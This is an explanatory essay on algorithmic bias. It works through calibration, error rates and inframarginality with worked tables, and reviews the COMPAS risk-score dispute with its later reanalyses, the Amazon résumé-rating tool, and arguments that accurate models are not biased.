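# Algorithmic bias: do unequal outcomes show a biased model, or a world that differs from what observers expected?

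## What a measured disparity is, and what "bias" can mean

Algorithmic bias commonly means unequal or unfair treatment of different groups of people by a computer system. Courts, lenders, employers, universities and hospitals use software to predict, for example, whether a borrower will repay a loan or whether the police will arrest a defendant again. These predictions help determine who gets credit, a job, a college place or release before trial. When researchers break the results down by race, sex or some other grouping, they often find a difference. A disparity is a measured difference between groups in a system's decisions, scores or errors, whatever the cause.

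The idea of algorithmic bias is older than the present wave of machine learning. In 1996 Friedman and Nissenbaum sorted bias in computer systems into three kinds: preexisting bias comes from society, technical bias from the limits of the technology, and emergent bias from the way people come to use a system. The idea reached a wider public in 2016, when journalists at ProPublica reported racial disparities in COMPAS, a score of reoffending risk that many US courts use. Abeba Birhane's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science now applies the term to "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate performance or outcomes". This definition is broad enough that two people who both call a system biased may be making different complaints, since a system can be inaccurate without being unjust and, on some views, the reverse is also possible.

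### How a learned system reaches a decision

Conventional software follows rules written by a programmer, while a learned system derives its rule from past cases. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the steps with a firm that wants to predict which applicants will do well. Its staff first collect training data, which are records of past employees with one row per person. They choose one column as the outcome to predict and decide which of the other columns (schooling, experience, test results) the software may use. A statistical procedure then looks for the combination of those columns that best predicts the outcome. Finally, the staff test the resulting rule on "hold-out" records that they didn't use to fit it, because a rule can match the quirks of old data perfectly and still fail on new people.

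The choice of outcome matters more than it may seem. Suppose a city wants to hire good police officers. Some past officers made many arrests, while others were good at building trust with residents. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if the designers choose arrests as the outcome, the system will rank highly the applicants who resemble officers with many arrests, and over time the whole department will shift toward that kind of officer. By contrast, the designers don't have to decide whether left-handedness counts. If left-handed and right-handed officers performed equally well in the records, the procedure gives handedness no weight.

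People use "algorithm" for both the procedure that trains a model and the trained model itself, which causes a lot of confusion. Kleinberg and colleagues call the procedure the "trainer" and the model the "screener". The trainer takes in a dataset and produces a screener, which takes in one applicant and produces a prediction. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, make the same distinction and add that discussions of algorithmic bias are nearly always about the trained model.

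This distinction was central to a public dispute in June 2020, after a tool for sharpening blurred pictures turned a recognizable photograph of Barack Obama into the face of a white man. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, blamed the data and said that the same system trained on faces from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's AI ethics team, disputed this. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, rejects the general form of LeCun's claim, and one of her examples needs no faulty data. It uses k-means, a standard procedure that sorts points into clusters by placing cluster centres to minimize the total distance from points to their centres. If the data contain one large, spread-out group and one small group some way off, k-means with two clusters can place both centres inside the large group and leave the small group's members as outliers.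 Ghadiri and colleagues, who devised the example, made a simple change to the quantity being minimized, and each group got its own centre. LeCun may well have been right about the Obama picture, but "the bias is in the data" is false as a general statement about learned systems, because the quantity a designer chooses to minimize can also favour the larger group.

The trained model usually produces a score, often an estimated probability, which someone has to turn into a decision. They usually do this by flagging everyone whose score is above a threshold. If wrongly flagging a person is exactly as bad as wrongly passing one over, a threshold at a probability of one half minimizes the total harm. If false alarms are worse, the threshold should be higher. Choosing a threshold therefore requires a judgment about how bad each kind of mistake is, which no dataset contains.

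The outcome column is used in training, and evaluators also check the model's predictions against it. In that second role they call it the ground truth. Very often it is a proxy label, a recorded outcome that stands in for the one of interest, as arrest stands in for offending. Fazelpour and Danks use the case of a university that wants to predict "student success", which could mean grades, salary after graduation or the respect of fellow students. Whichever it picks, the university has no such records for applicants it turned away, a gap that researchers call selective labels. If the records include informal judgments by staff, the errors in them may differ between groups, which is label bias.

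### One example in numbers

Suppose a court tests a model that marks each defendant as high risk or low risk. The defendants belong to two groups, A and B, with 1,000 people in each. During the test, the court releases everyone regardless of their mark, so it can observe whether the police arrest each person again. In both groups, 60% of people marked high risk are rearrested, compared with 20% of people marked low risk. However, the model marks 500 members of A as high risk and only 250 members of B.

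| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk mark, rearrested | 300 | 150 |
| High-risk mark, not rearrested | 200 | 100 |
| Low-risk mark, rearrested | 100 | 150 |
| Low-risk mark, not rearrested | 400 | 600 |
| **Base rate** | 40% | 30% |
| **Selection rate** | 50% | 25% |
| **False positive rate** | 33.3% | 14.3% |
| **False negative rate** | 25% | 50% |
| **Positive predictive value** | 60% | 60% |
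| **Share of marks that prove correct** | 70% | 75% |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome in question. In group A, 300 plus 100 people out of 1,000 have it, or 40%. The selection rate is the share of a group that the system flags, accepts or rejects. Here it is the share marked high-risk.

The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the system flagged anyway. In group A, the police did not rearrest 600 people, and the system had marked 200 of them as high-risk, or one in three. In group B, it was 100 of 700, or one in seven. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the system failed to flag, which was 100 of 400 in A and 150 of 300 in B. The model therefore wrongly marks people in A as high-risk more than twice as often as people in B, but misses twice as large a share of the people in B who are rearrested.

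Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who turn out to have the outcome, and it is 60% in both groups. A related property, calibration, means that people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whichever group they belong to. This model is calibrated because the rearrest rate is 60% for high scores and 20% for low scores in both A and B. Calibration describes everyone with the same score taken together, so a judge cannot use it to identify which 60 of 100 high-risk defendants the police will arrest again.

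A little algebra shows where the unequal error rates come from. Write *s* for a group's selection rate and *p* for its base rate. Since 60% of the flagged and 20% of the unflagged are rearrested,

*p* = 0.6*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*) = 0.2 + 0.4*s*

false positive rate = 0.4*s* / (1 − *p*)

false negative rate = 0.2(1 − *s*) / *p*

The figures for the two groups are calculated the same way, except that *s* is 0.5 for group A and 0.25 for group B. A mark means the same thing in both groups, but the error rates still differ because more of A's members have the high mark.

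A judge and a defendant may care about different rows. A judge who reads "high risk" on a file learns the same thing about a defendant from either group. But a defendant who will stay out of trouble has a one in three chance of being marked high risk in group A and a one in seven chance in group B. Researchers have turned both concerns into formal requirements. Calibration requires that a score mean the same thing in each group, and equalized odds requires that false positive and false negative rates both be equal across groups. A third requirement, demographic parity, is that selection rates be equal. The court's model satisfies only calibration, and more care alone would not make it satisfy all three, because mathematicians have proved that such requirements generally conflict when base rates differ.

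The table doesn't show what caused the gap. Kleinberg and colleagues treat discrimination as a problem of working out what produced a gap. The rule may use group membership directly. The designers may have chosen an outcome, or a set of inputs, that puts one group at a disadvantage, or the rule may make poor use of the inputs it has. The gap may also come from outside the decision, as when pupils from badly funded schools send in weaker college applications. Any of these causes, or several together, could produce A's 50% and B's 25%, so even a large disparity is only a starting point for an inquiry.

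### Senses of "bias"

In machine learning, "bias" has a technical meaning that does not involve groups of people. Any finite set of examples fits countless general rules, and a learner that relied on the examples alone could only repeat them, so it needs some further ground for preferring one rule to another. The computer scientist Mitchell called any such ground a bias in 1980, and researchers now call it inductive bias. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) retraces Mitchell's argument that prediction is impossible without it. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) gives the example of a learner that considers only straight lines, *y* = *Ax* + *B*, and so can never capture the curve *y* = *x*², however much data it receives. Removing all inductive bias from an algorithm would therefore stop it from learning. Inductive bias can still affect groups unequally, as it did with the k-means procedure,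 solely because the procedure favors small total distances.

Statisticians call an estimate biased if it misses the true value in a consistent direction. Stinson imagines a survey whose sign-up sheet hangs near the top of a notice board. Tall people are more likely to reach it, so the average height in the sample is above that of the population. By this definition, the court's model gives unbiased estimates of rearrest. Half of group A scores 60% and half scores 20%, so A's average score is 40%. B's average is 30%, and both averages match the groups' rearrest rates. But if the police arrest members of A more readily than members of B for the same conduct, the same scores are biased as estimates of offending.

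Most people outside these fields use "bias" to mean wrongful discrimination. Friedman and Nissenbaum held that a system discriminates unfairly if it denies people a good, or assigns them a bad result, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. Whether the grounds are inappropriate often depends on the task rather than the rule. Alphabetical order is harmless at a conference registration desk, but Stinson describes how school boards in the Toronto area used it to assign children to online classes in 2020, and then could not hire teachers fast enough. The classes at the end of the alphabet had to wait, so children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late.

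All of these uses treat bias as deviation from a standard, which is how Danks and London (2017) define it in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*. They stress that the same thing can deviate from one standard and meet another. For example, they describe a self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh, which may be unbiased as a model of Pittsburgh traffic and badly biased as a model of American traffic. When they wrote, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers in the United States and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both figures are far from women's share of the population, but whether either shows a moral wrong depends on what the distribution ought to be and how it came about. The percentages alone don't establish either of these. The baseline is the distribution that an observer takes as correct and compares a system with.

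The standards can conflict. Danks and London suggest that a health service whose past allocation of care was unjust might train its model on data altered to reflect the allocation it wants. The model would then be statistically biased in order to meet a moral standard.

Philosophers disagree about whether to recognize a neutral sense of "bias". According to a review of Thomas Kelly's book *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kelly treats all bias as systematic departure from a norm or standard, and distinguishes a pejorative sense, which applies to an unfair referee, from an innocuous one, which applies to a weighted coin. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing the innocuous sense.

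Edenberg and Wood (2023), in *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias*, have a more practical worry. They see value in stating in each case which notion of bias is at issue, which groups it affects, and at what stage of a system's life it arises. But they think it is a mistake to then treat "bias" as a neutral umbrella term for every deviation from a norm. When the public calls for an end to algorithmic bias, it is calling for an end to prejudice and injustice. If bias is mere deviation, no system can be free of it, and a company can dismiss the demand as impossible. They discuss talking directly about justice and equity instead, though they concede that this may only restart the same disputes over definitions. Their warning about how firms might exploit the vocabulary is fair. But a standard is still needed, since a charge of injustice presupposes one too, and Danks and London themselves ask anyone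 who alleges harmful bias to state which norm the system has broken.

*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* describes a case in which a bank's algorithm lends less often to members of an ethnic minority. The difference disappears among applicants with the same income, assets, education and credit history. The minority does worse on those measures because of discrimination in schools, housing and work, and its members are less likely to repay. One observer finds no bias because the algorithm assesses repayment accurately, while another finds bias because refusing these loans widens an unjust gap in wealth. They agree on every fact about the bank, so a better audit would not settle their disagreement.

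Under a purely descriptive definition in the same work, an algorithm is biased if its predictive accuracy differs between groups. If accuracy means the share of correct marks, the court's model is biased by that definition, because its accuracy is 70% in group A and 75% in group B. Few people would base a moral complaint on those five points alone, and according to the work, no moral conclusion follows from such a difference without a further premise.

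### Four views of the same table

People who look at figures like the court's tend to take one of four positions. Some hold that the system is biased because its mistakes and burdens fall unequally, with harmless members of A more than twice as likely as those of B to be marked high-risk. Others hold that a model is not biased if its scores mean the same thing for everyone, and that the disparity reflects a difference in the world that observers did not expect or do not welcome. Others object that the recorded outcomes are wrong, so agreement with them proves little about the conduct the court cares about. And some hold that we should judge the court's decision to use such a score at all, and the conditions that left the two groups with different records, rather than the algorithm.

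## The view that unequal errors and outcomes show a biased system

On this view, a system is biased if its mistakes and burdens fall more heavily on one group than on another, regardless of what its designers intended or whether its inputs include race or sex. The view became famous through the 2016 dispute over the COMPAS risk score. In *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the newsroom ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) wrote that the software was "biased against blacks". Its developer, Northpointe (now equivant), denied this. Because ProPublica had put its data online, other researchers could check both sides' calculations, and they found mistakes that neither side had noticed.

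### ProPublica's analysis

In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer a questionnaire when they are booked into jail. The COMPAS software combines the answers with criminal records to produce scores from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the reporters tested these scores. They obtained records for all 18,610 people scored in the county in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 whose scores dated from before trial, because the county used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release. They then matched names and dates of birth to court records running up to 1 April 2016. A defendant counted as a recidivist if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years. The reporters left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. (Arrest is again a proxy label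 for offending.)

A false positive rate requires a yes-or-no prediction, but the scores were on a ten-point scale, so the reporters grouped medium and high scores as "higher risk". They cited Northpointe's guide, which told practitioners that supervision agencies are more interested in medium and high scores than in low ones. The reporters counted 7,214 people, most of them Black or white, as having enough follow-up.

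| ProPublica's two-year sample | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| Selection rate (medium or high score) | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who had no new arrest, 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (45%) and 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23%) had a higher-risk score. The opposite mistake, a low score for someone the police arrested again, was far more common for white defendants. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 and above as high risk, these false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, so the ratio between them grew from about two to about three.

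ProPublica also asked whether race was still associated with a higher score among otherwise similar defendants. It used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a result while the other factors stay fixed. The result was a medium or high score, and the factors were race, sex, age band, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge and whether the person was later arrested again. The odds of a higher score for a Black defendant were about 1.6 times those for a comparable white defendant. ProPublica reported this as "45 percent more likely". That figure fits the model's reference case, a man between 25 and 45 who faces a felony charge and has no prior offences and no later arrest. His chance of a higher score is about 18% if he is white and 26% if he is Black.

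### Northpointe and the criminologists reply

Northpointe responded with a 37-page critique. ProPublica quotes the company as calling the pattern "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are distributed differently. Northpointe argued that COMPAS was unbiased because it was equally predictive for Black and white defendants. It also said that ProPublica's error rates were of no practical use to criminal justice staff, who cannot know in advance which defendants will not reoffend.

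The fullest independent defence came from three criminologists, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016). They took ProPublica's files, kept the 5,278 Black and white defendants with complete records, and applied a standard test for bias from educational and psychological testing, which in effect checks for calibration. Among low-risk defendants, 29% of white and 35% of Black people were rearrested. The figures were 53% and 56% for medium risk, and 73% and 75% for high risk. Without the score in their regression, Black defendants had 1.45 times the odds of rearrest of white defendants of the same age and sex. With the score included, the ratio fell to 1.09, which is not statistically distinguishable from no difference. The positive predictive value of a medium or high score, meaning the share of people given one who were rearrested, was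 65% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants.

Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had tested the recidivism scales on people awaiting trial, although Northpointe had built them for people on probation or parole. This objection is less damaging than it sounds, because Broward County did use the scores before trial, and defendants still bear the consequences when a court assesses them with the wrong instrument. Flores and colleagues also objected, correctly, that ProPublica had reported a racial difference in how well the score separated risky from safe defendants based on a p-value of 0.0578, which misses the usual cut-off of 0.05 even though the sample had more than 10,000 people.

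But the critics also found a gap in error rates, with false positive rates of 42% for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants. When only high-risk scores were counted as predictions of reoffending, as the critics recommended trying, the rates were 14% and 5%. They disagreed with ProPublica about what the gap means. They thought that such figures misused a score meant to convey probabilities, and that a difference in arrest rates reflects defendants and the justice system rather than the test.

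Some of ProPublica's counter-arguments don't hold up. In its reply to the company, ProPublica wrote that 45% of higher-risk Black defendants were misclassified, against 23% of comparably scored white defendants. Those figures are the percentages of defendants with no new arrest who had received higher-risk scores. Among defendants with higher-risk scores, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants had no new arrest, so the order is reversed. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* makes a similar mistake with likelihood ratios, which divide the share of recidivists who get a high score by the share of non-recidivists who do. The ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, and the reporters concluded that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black one. But a likelihood ratio measures how far a score should move an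 estimate from the group's base rate. The base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so the resulting estimates are 63% and 59%, which match ProPublica's table.

A better argument in the same exchange is that COMPAS seemed to overestimate crime among Black defendants and underestimate it among white defendants. It labeled 59% of Black defendants higher risk when only 51% were arrested again, and 35% of white defendants when 39% were. However, the invented court's calibrated model also flags more people in group A than are rearrested, and fewer in group B. A higher-risk label only means that someone's score is above a cutoff, so the number of labels need not match the number of arrests.

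### Two reanalyses

ProPublica made an error in building its two-year data file that no one publicly pointed out for three years. A researcher needs two years of records to know that someone went two years without a new arrest. ProPublica's records stopped on 1 April 2016, so the sample should have excluded anyone screened after 1 April 2014. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted defendants by screening date and found 998 people past the cutoff. All were recidivists, because ProPublica had kept late entrants who had a new arrest and dropped those who didn't. As a result, the file's recidivism rate was 45.1% instead of 36.2%.

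Correcting the mistake weakens the defence of COMPAS as a useful guide for judges more than it weakens ProPublica's headline. The false positive rates stay at 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, because the file already included all the eligible people with no new arrest. False negative rates barely change, because the 998 extra people had higher-risk scores about as often as the other recidivists did (62% against 63%). Positive predictive values fall from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants. Nearly half of all defendants with a medium or high score had no new arrest within two years. Northpointe and Flores and colleagues had used the same file, and Barenstein notes that neither caught the problem. The correction does not support the idea that a higher-risk score overstated the risk of Black defendants relative to white ones, since positive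 predictive value is still lower for white defendants and the gap widens from four points to six.

ProPublica's regression is weaker evidence of bias. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to infer part of the COMPAS formula from its scores. They looked at people with no known criminal history before their current arrest, who should have the lowest possible scores for their age. A curve along the bottom of the plotted scores should therefore show what age contributes. The curve falls steeply at younger ages and then flattens. But ProPublica's regression sorted everyone into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, over 45) and treated each band as uniform. In Broward County the median Black defendant was 27 and the median white defendant 33. Within a wide band, younger people have higher scores and more of them are Black, so the regression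 can attribute an effect of age to race.

Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their age curve from the scores and tried to predict what remained, with and without race among the inputs. Adding race reduced the typical error by only 2% or 3%. They hypothesized that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly once age and criminal history are taken into account. The evidence doesn't support a stronger claim, because they had none of the questionnaire answers about work, education or drug use, and only the developer could confirm the formula. They did show that ProPublica's 45% figure is unreliable, and it should no longer count as evidence that the score treats similar defendants differently by race.

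In a 2018 preprint, Rudin, Wang and Coker tested a deliberately crude rule that predicts a new arrest for anyone aged 24 or under and none for anyone older. The rule's false positive rate was about ten percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, and its false negative rate was about ten points higher for white defendants. Both gaps are roughly half the size of those for COMPAS. A simple rule that uses age and the number of prior offences produces gaps as large as those of COMPAS. Rudin and colleagues ask whether ProPublica would have called the age rule biased. They argue that ProPublica, by controlling for age and criminal record in its regression, implied that a score based only on those two things would be fair, yet such a score fails ProPublica's other test, which compares error rates between the two groups.

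The gap in error rates appears in the original data, the critics' tables and the corrected sample, at either cut-off. So does the finding that similar scores went with broadly similar rearrest rates, though every analysis that used the faulty file overstated those rates. No one has shown from these data that COMPAS would score two people differently because one was Black.

### Who pays for a mistake

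Even if a score means the same thing for everyone, the simplest reason to care about error rates is the harm that mistakes do to defendants who would not reoffend. If a court holds such a person because of a high score, they lose days or months of freedom and perhaps a job, and the public gains nothing. In Broward County, a Black defendant who would not reoffend was almost twice as likely as a white one to face this risk. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective, "but from the perspective of a criminal defendant it could be biased".

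In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that a measure such as positive predictive value ensures that a score means the same thing in each group. It therefore concerns what a judge ought to believe about the person scored, whereas fairness usually concerns how people treat one another. A judge may hold an accurate belief about a defendant's risk and still have to decide how much risk justifies locking someone up. Hellman therefore thinks that equal predictive accuracy is a poor measure of fairness, and she proposes looking at the ratio of false positives to false negatives.

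The ratio of false positives to false negatives shows how many harmless people are wrongly flagged for each dangerous person missed. People can reasonably disagree about how high that ratio should be, but it is harder to defend accepting a higher one for Black defendants. ProPublica's table shows 805 false positives and 532 false negatives among Black defendants, a ratio of about 1.5 to 1. Among white defendants, the counts are 349 and 461, or about 0.8 to 1. Barenstein's correction removes many of the false negatives and raises the ratios to roughly 2.2 and 1.1, so the ratio for Black defendants is still about double that for white defendants.

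Hellman claims only that unequal ratios give important reasons to suspect unfairness, not that they are themselves unfair. She is right to be cautious, because a designer can apply a single standard to everyone and still get unequal ratios. The invented court uses one model and one cut-off, yet it has two false positives for each false negative in group A and only two for every three in group B. No official decided that harmless members of A matter less. Statisticians call this effect inframarginality, and it is the main reason many of them reject error rates as a test. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that even a perfectly fair algorithm could have unequal error rates.

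There is a further difficulty with treating the gap itself as the injury. Broward County could have closed it by giving higher-risk scores to more harmless white defendants, which would have helped no Black defendant at all. What a wrongly flagged person has reason to want is fewer mistakes. Hellman's view fits this well, since she argues that making algorithms more accurate overall would lessen the unfairness, and that designers should sometimes use race to do so. (She thinks the law stands in the way of this less than many people assume.)

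The argument also depends on how courts use the score, since a high score does not harm a defendant if the judge ignores it. Barenstein notes that it is unclear how much judges rely on COMPAS when they set bail, though he cites work by Cowgill, on the same Broward data, that found a noticeable effect where a score crosses from one risk class to the next. ProPublica measured how often people who did not reoffend were labelled as risky, but the harm from those labels would need a separate estimate.

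### Proof, evidence and diagnosis

Some people who point to a disparity are making stronger claims than others. *Machine Bias* treats the gap in error rates as proof of bias. That works only if "biased" means that errors fall unequally, in which case the gap is itself the bias and needs no further explanation. The age rule is no objection to this view. Anyone can read and check the rule, but it still places more of its mistakes on Black defendants, who are no better off for knowing the formula. This position is consistent, and it keeps attention on the people harmed by the errors. But under this definition, calling a system biased no longer identifies a fault in it. Almost any useful, calibrated predictor of rearrest would be biased in this sense wherever base rates differ much between groups, so calling COMPAS biased would not tell a court whether a replacement could do better.

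A disparity can instead serve as evidence that obliges the developer to explain it. The case for this was strong in 2016 because only Northpointe knew how its product calculated scores. The company gave ProPublica the basics of its formula but not the calculations, and ProPublica wrote that neither defendants nor the public could see what might be driving the disparity. Outsiders were unsure even about the inputs. Researchers described COMPAS as a model with 137 inputs until 2018, when equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* stated that most of the 137 items assess a person's needs and are not used in the risk score. Northpointe did explain that the error rates differed because the groups' scores were distributed differently. This accounts for the gap given the scores, but not for why the scores differed or whether a court should be asking the questions behind them. The questionnaire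 includes an item on how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage.

How much explaining a gap requires should depend on how surprising it is. Menghani, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact*, offer a way to set the amount. They imagine a group in which everyone has a 51% chance of reoffending and another in which everyone has a 49% chance. With a cut-off at 50%, the false positive rate is 100% in the first group and zero in the second. The scores are perfectly accurate, yet a two-point difference in risk seems a poor excuse for treating the groups so differently. If the risks were 99% and 1%, the same gap would look reasonable. Their criterion therefore allows a gap in false positive rates only up to a fixed multiple of the difference in risk:

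false positive rate of group − false positive rate of others ≤ *λ* × (average risk in group − average risk among others)

They compute both averages among people who did not go on to reoffend. If *λ* is 2, a ten-point difference in risk makes a gap of up to twenty points acceptable. If *λ* is zero, no gap is acceptable, and if it is very large, almost any difference in risk makes any gap acceptable. The user sets *λ* by deciding how bad each kind of mistake is compared with an imbalance between groups. ProPublica and Northpointe would still disagree, but about the value of *λ*, which each side could at least state.

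The weakest use of a disparity is as a reason to look more closely, with no presumption about what will be found. Employers in the United States often screen their hiring tools this way with the four-fifths rule, which flags a tool when one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* warns that this is a crude test and not a legal rule for establishing discrimination. The rule flags some practices that need no scrutiny and misses others that do. For example, a tool might mark women down for a reason unrelated to the job but still select men and women at equal rates, if the women who applied happened to be stronger candidates.

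Reuters reported in October 2018 that Amazon began building software in 2014 that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The company trained the models on résumés it had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 it had realized that the software did not rate candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. According to Reuters's sources, the software gave lower ratings to résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to graduates of two women's colleges.

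This kind of finding differs from those in the COMPAS dispute. Two applicants with the same skills and history could get different ratings because one had captained a women's team, and people can see what is wrong with that without comparing error rates or agreeing on a definition of fairness. The obvious repair was to make the programs neutral towards those particular terms. Amazon's engineers did this, but they could not be sure that the models would not sort candidates in other ways that disadvantaged women. The company disbanded the project team by the start of 2017. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

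## The view that an accurate model is not biased

Few models that produce unequal results have a fault as obvious as the one in Amazon's résumé software. Some people hold that a model is biased only if it misrepresents the world. In their view, unequal results from an accurate model reflect a fact that observers did not expect or do not like, and calling the model biased mistakes that fact for a fault in the model.

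### True results and unwelcome ones

In *It's Not Bias When Artificial Intelligence Tells Us Something True and Uncomfortable*, the technology writer Daniel Miessler (2017) separates two situations that he thinks people confuse. In one, the training data don't represent reality, perhaps because of how they were sampled, and the model predicts badly. In the other, the data are accurate and the result offends someone. He imagines a system that recommends a skin-whitening product to a woman in Shanghai. Critics in San Francisco might call it biased against people of colour, but if she and many similar customers want the product, the recommendation was a good match. Miessler expects companies to come under pressure to treat offensive results as broken ones, and so to apologize and write rules that block them, even though more and better data would produce the same results. He doesn't object to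 all such rules, but he considers them product decisions rather than corrections of an error. The distinction is sound, but he doesn't explain how to tell which situation one is in, and both look the same to someone who sees only the output.

In *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence* (The Spectator, 2020), the computer scientist Pedro Domingos goes further, writing that algorithms "mathematically incapable of bias" are taking over decisions from biased humans. He argues that learning algorithms are formulas with no knowledge of race or sex, so they can no more be racist than *y* = *ax* + *b* can. He concludes that "debiasing" them means adding bias. For example, if a credit card company makes its software accept equal numbers of women and men, the software may reject more of the qualified applicants. He concedes that data and data scientists can be biased.

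That concession gives away more than he seems to think. The statistician Gelman (2020), in *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made by “algorithms …”*, replied that if *x* is biased, then *ax* + *b* is biased too. Suppose managers rate women one point lower than men who do the same work, and a firm predicts performance by doubling the rating and adding three. The arithmetic is flawless, and every woman's prediction is two points too low. Gelman agrees with Domingos that attempts at debiasing can make things worse, and that a number can be biased in one setting and not in another. But he sees no reason to be confident that existing software for credit or parole is unbiased, since people chose its structure and its inputs. Part of the quarrel is over the word "algorithm", which Domingos uses for the training procedure and his critics for the trained model. (Even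 for training procedures he is too confident, as the k-means example showed.)

Stucchio (2016), a data scientist, makes this argument with simulated students, a quarter of them Black. He predicts their first-year college grades from two test scores using linear regression, which finds the weighted sum of the inputs that comes closest to the recorded outcomes. In one simulation, Black students score half a point lower on both tests, and students with the same scores do equally well in college whatever their race. The regression gives race a weight of 0.03, close to zero, and predicts grades about 0.3 points lower on average for Black students. That prediction is correct in the simulation, so the disparity comes from the students' grades rather than from the model.

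In another simulation, the tests understate the ability of Black students by half a point, while the grades reflect ability accurately. With race among the inputs, the regression adds about 0.32 points to each Black student's prediction, which roughly cancels the error in the tests. When Stucchio removes race from the data, the regression cannot make this correction, and it predicts about 0.3 points less for a Black student than for an equally able white one. A model built to predict accurately can therefore correct a bias in its inputs, but only if it has the information it needs to do so.

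Stucchio acknowledges that a positive weight on race would also appear if the tests were fair and Black students did better in college for some other reason. The regression cannot distinguish this from bias in the tests. People also shouldn't assume in advance which group an error favours. Stucchio cites a study of real admissions data in which the usual predictors favoured Black applicants and slightly disadvantaged women and Asian applicants.

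The same problem appears in real data from Broward County. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, compared men and women with the same COMPAS score. Among people who scored seven, more than 60% of the men reoffended, compared with fewer than 50% of the women. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five. A judge who treated equal scores as equal risk would detain some women while releasing men who posed a greater risk. So people who hold the accuracy view need not defend every system, and they have clear grounds to object to COMPAS, though these differ from the complaint that made it famous. Wisconsin deals with the problem by using separate risk tools for men and women.

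### Two risk distributions and one threshold

The technical case against judging a model by its error rates begins with the decision to detain someone. Let *r* be the probability that a defendant will commit a crime if released, *b* the benefit of preventing that crime, and *c* the cost of detention. Detaining the defendant produces an expected gain of *rb* − *c*, which is positive when

*r* > *c* / *b*

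If the benefit of preventing a crime (*b*) is two and a half times the harm of detaining someone (*c*), the court should detain everyone whose risk is above 40%. The threshold is the same for everybody as long as *b* and *c* are. Suppose a court applies this threshold to 1,000 younger and 1,000 older defendants, and its risk estimates are exactly right.

| | Younger defendants | Older defendants |
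|---|---|---|
| 10% risk (released) | 100 | 400 |
| 30% risk (released) | 200 | 300 |
| 50% risk (detained) | 400 | 200 |
| 70% risk (detained) | 300 | 100 |
| **Base rate** | 48% | 30% |
| **False positive rate** | 56% | 19% |
| **False negative rate** | 15% | 43% |

The court detains 290 of the 520 younger defendants who would commit no crime. These 290 are the half of the defendants at 50% risk, and the 30% of those at 70% risk, who would not offend. It detains 130 of the 700 older defendants who would commit no crime. The false positive rate is therefore three times as high for the young, even though the court treats people with the same risk alike.

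This is another example of inframarginality. A double standard would show in the marginal cases, which are those closest to the threshold. Here the least risky people in detention have a 50% risk in both groups, so there is no double standard. A false positive rate also counts people far from the threshold, and their number depends on how risk is distributed in the group. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that unequal error rates usually reflect the shapes of these distributions more than the quality of the decisions.

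If the court raised the threshold for younger defendants to 60% to bring the two groups' false positive rates closer together, the younger group's rate would fall to 17%, close to the older group's 19%. But the court would then release 400 young people with a 50% risk while holding 200 older people with the same risk. The rate can also fall without anyone being treated better. If the police began arresting another 520 young people who pose no danger, and the court released them all, the false positive rate for the young would drop from 56% to 28%, because the harmless people in detention would be a smaller share of all harmless defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a crackdown on minor drug offences among Black residents, which would harm those residents while lowering their false positive rate.

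They also analysed the Broward data, in which police rearrested about 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. If 25% is the right risk threshold for both groups, the least harmful way to equalize false positive rates is to use about 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper prints these figures the other way round, but only this order fits its conclusions.) White defendants would then be held to too strict a standard, and there would be more violent crime in Black neighbourhoods, assuming most offenders harm people in their own communities.

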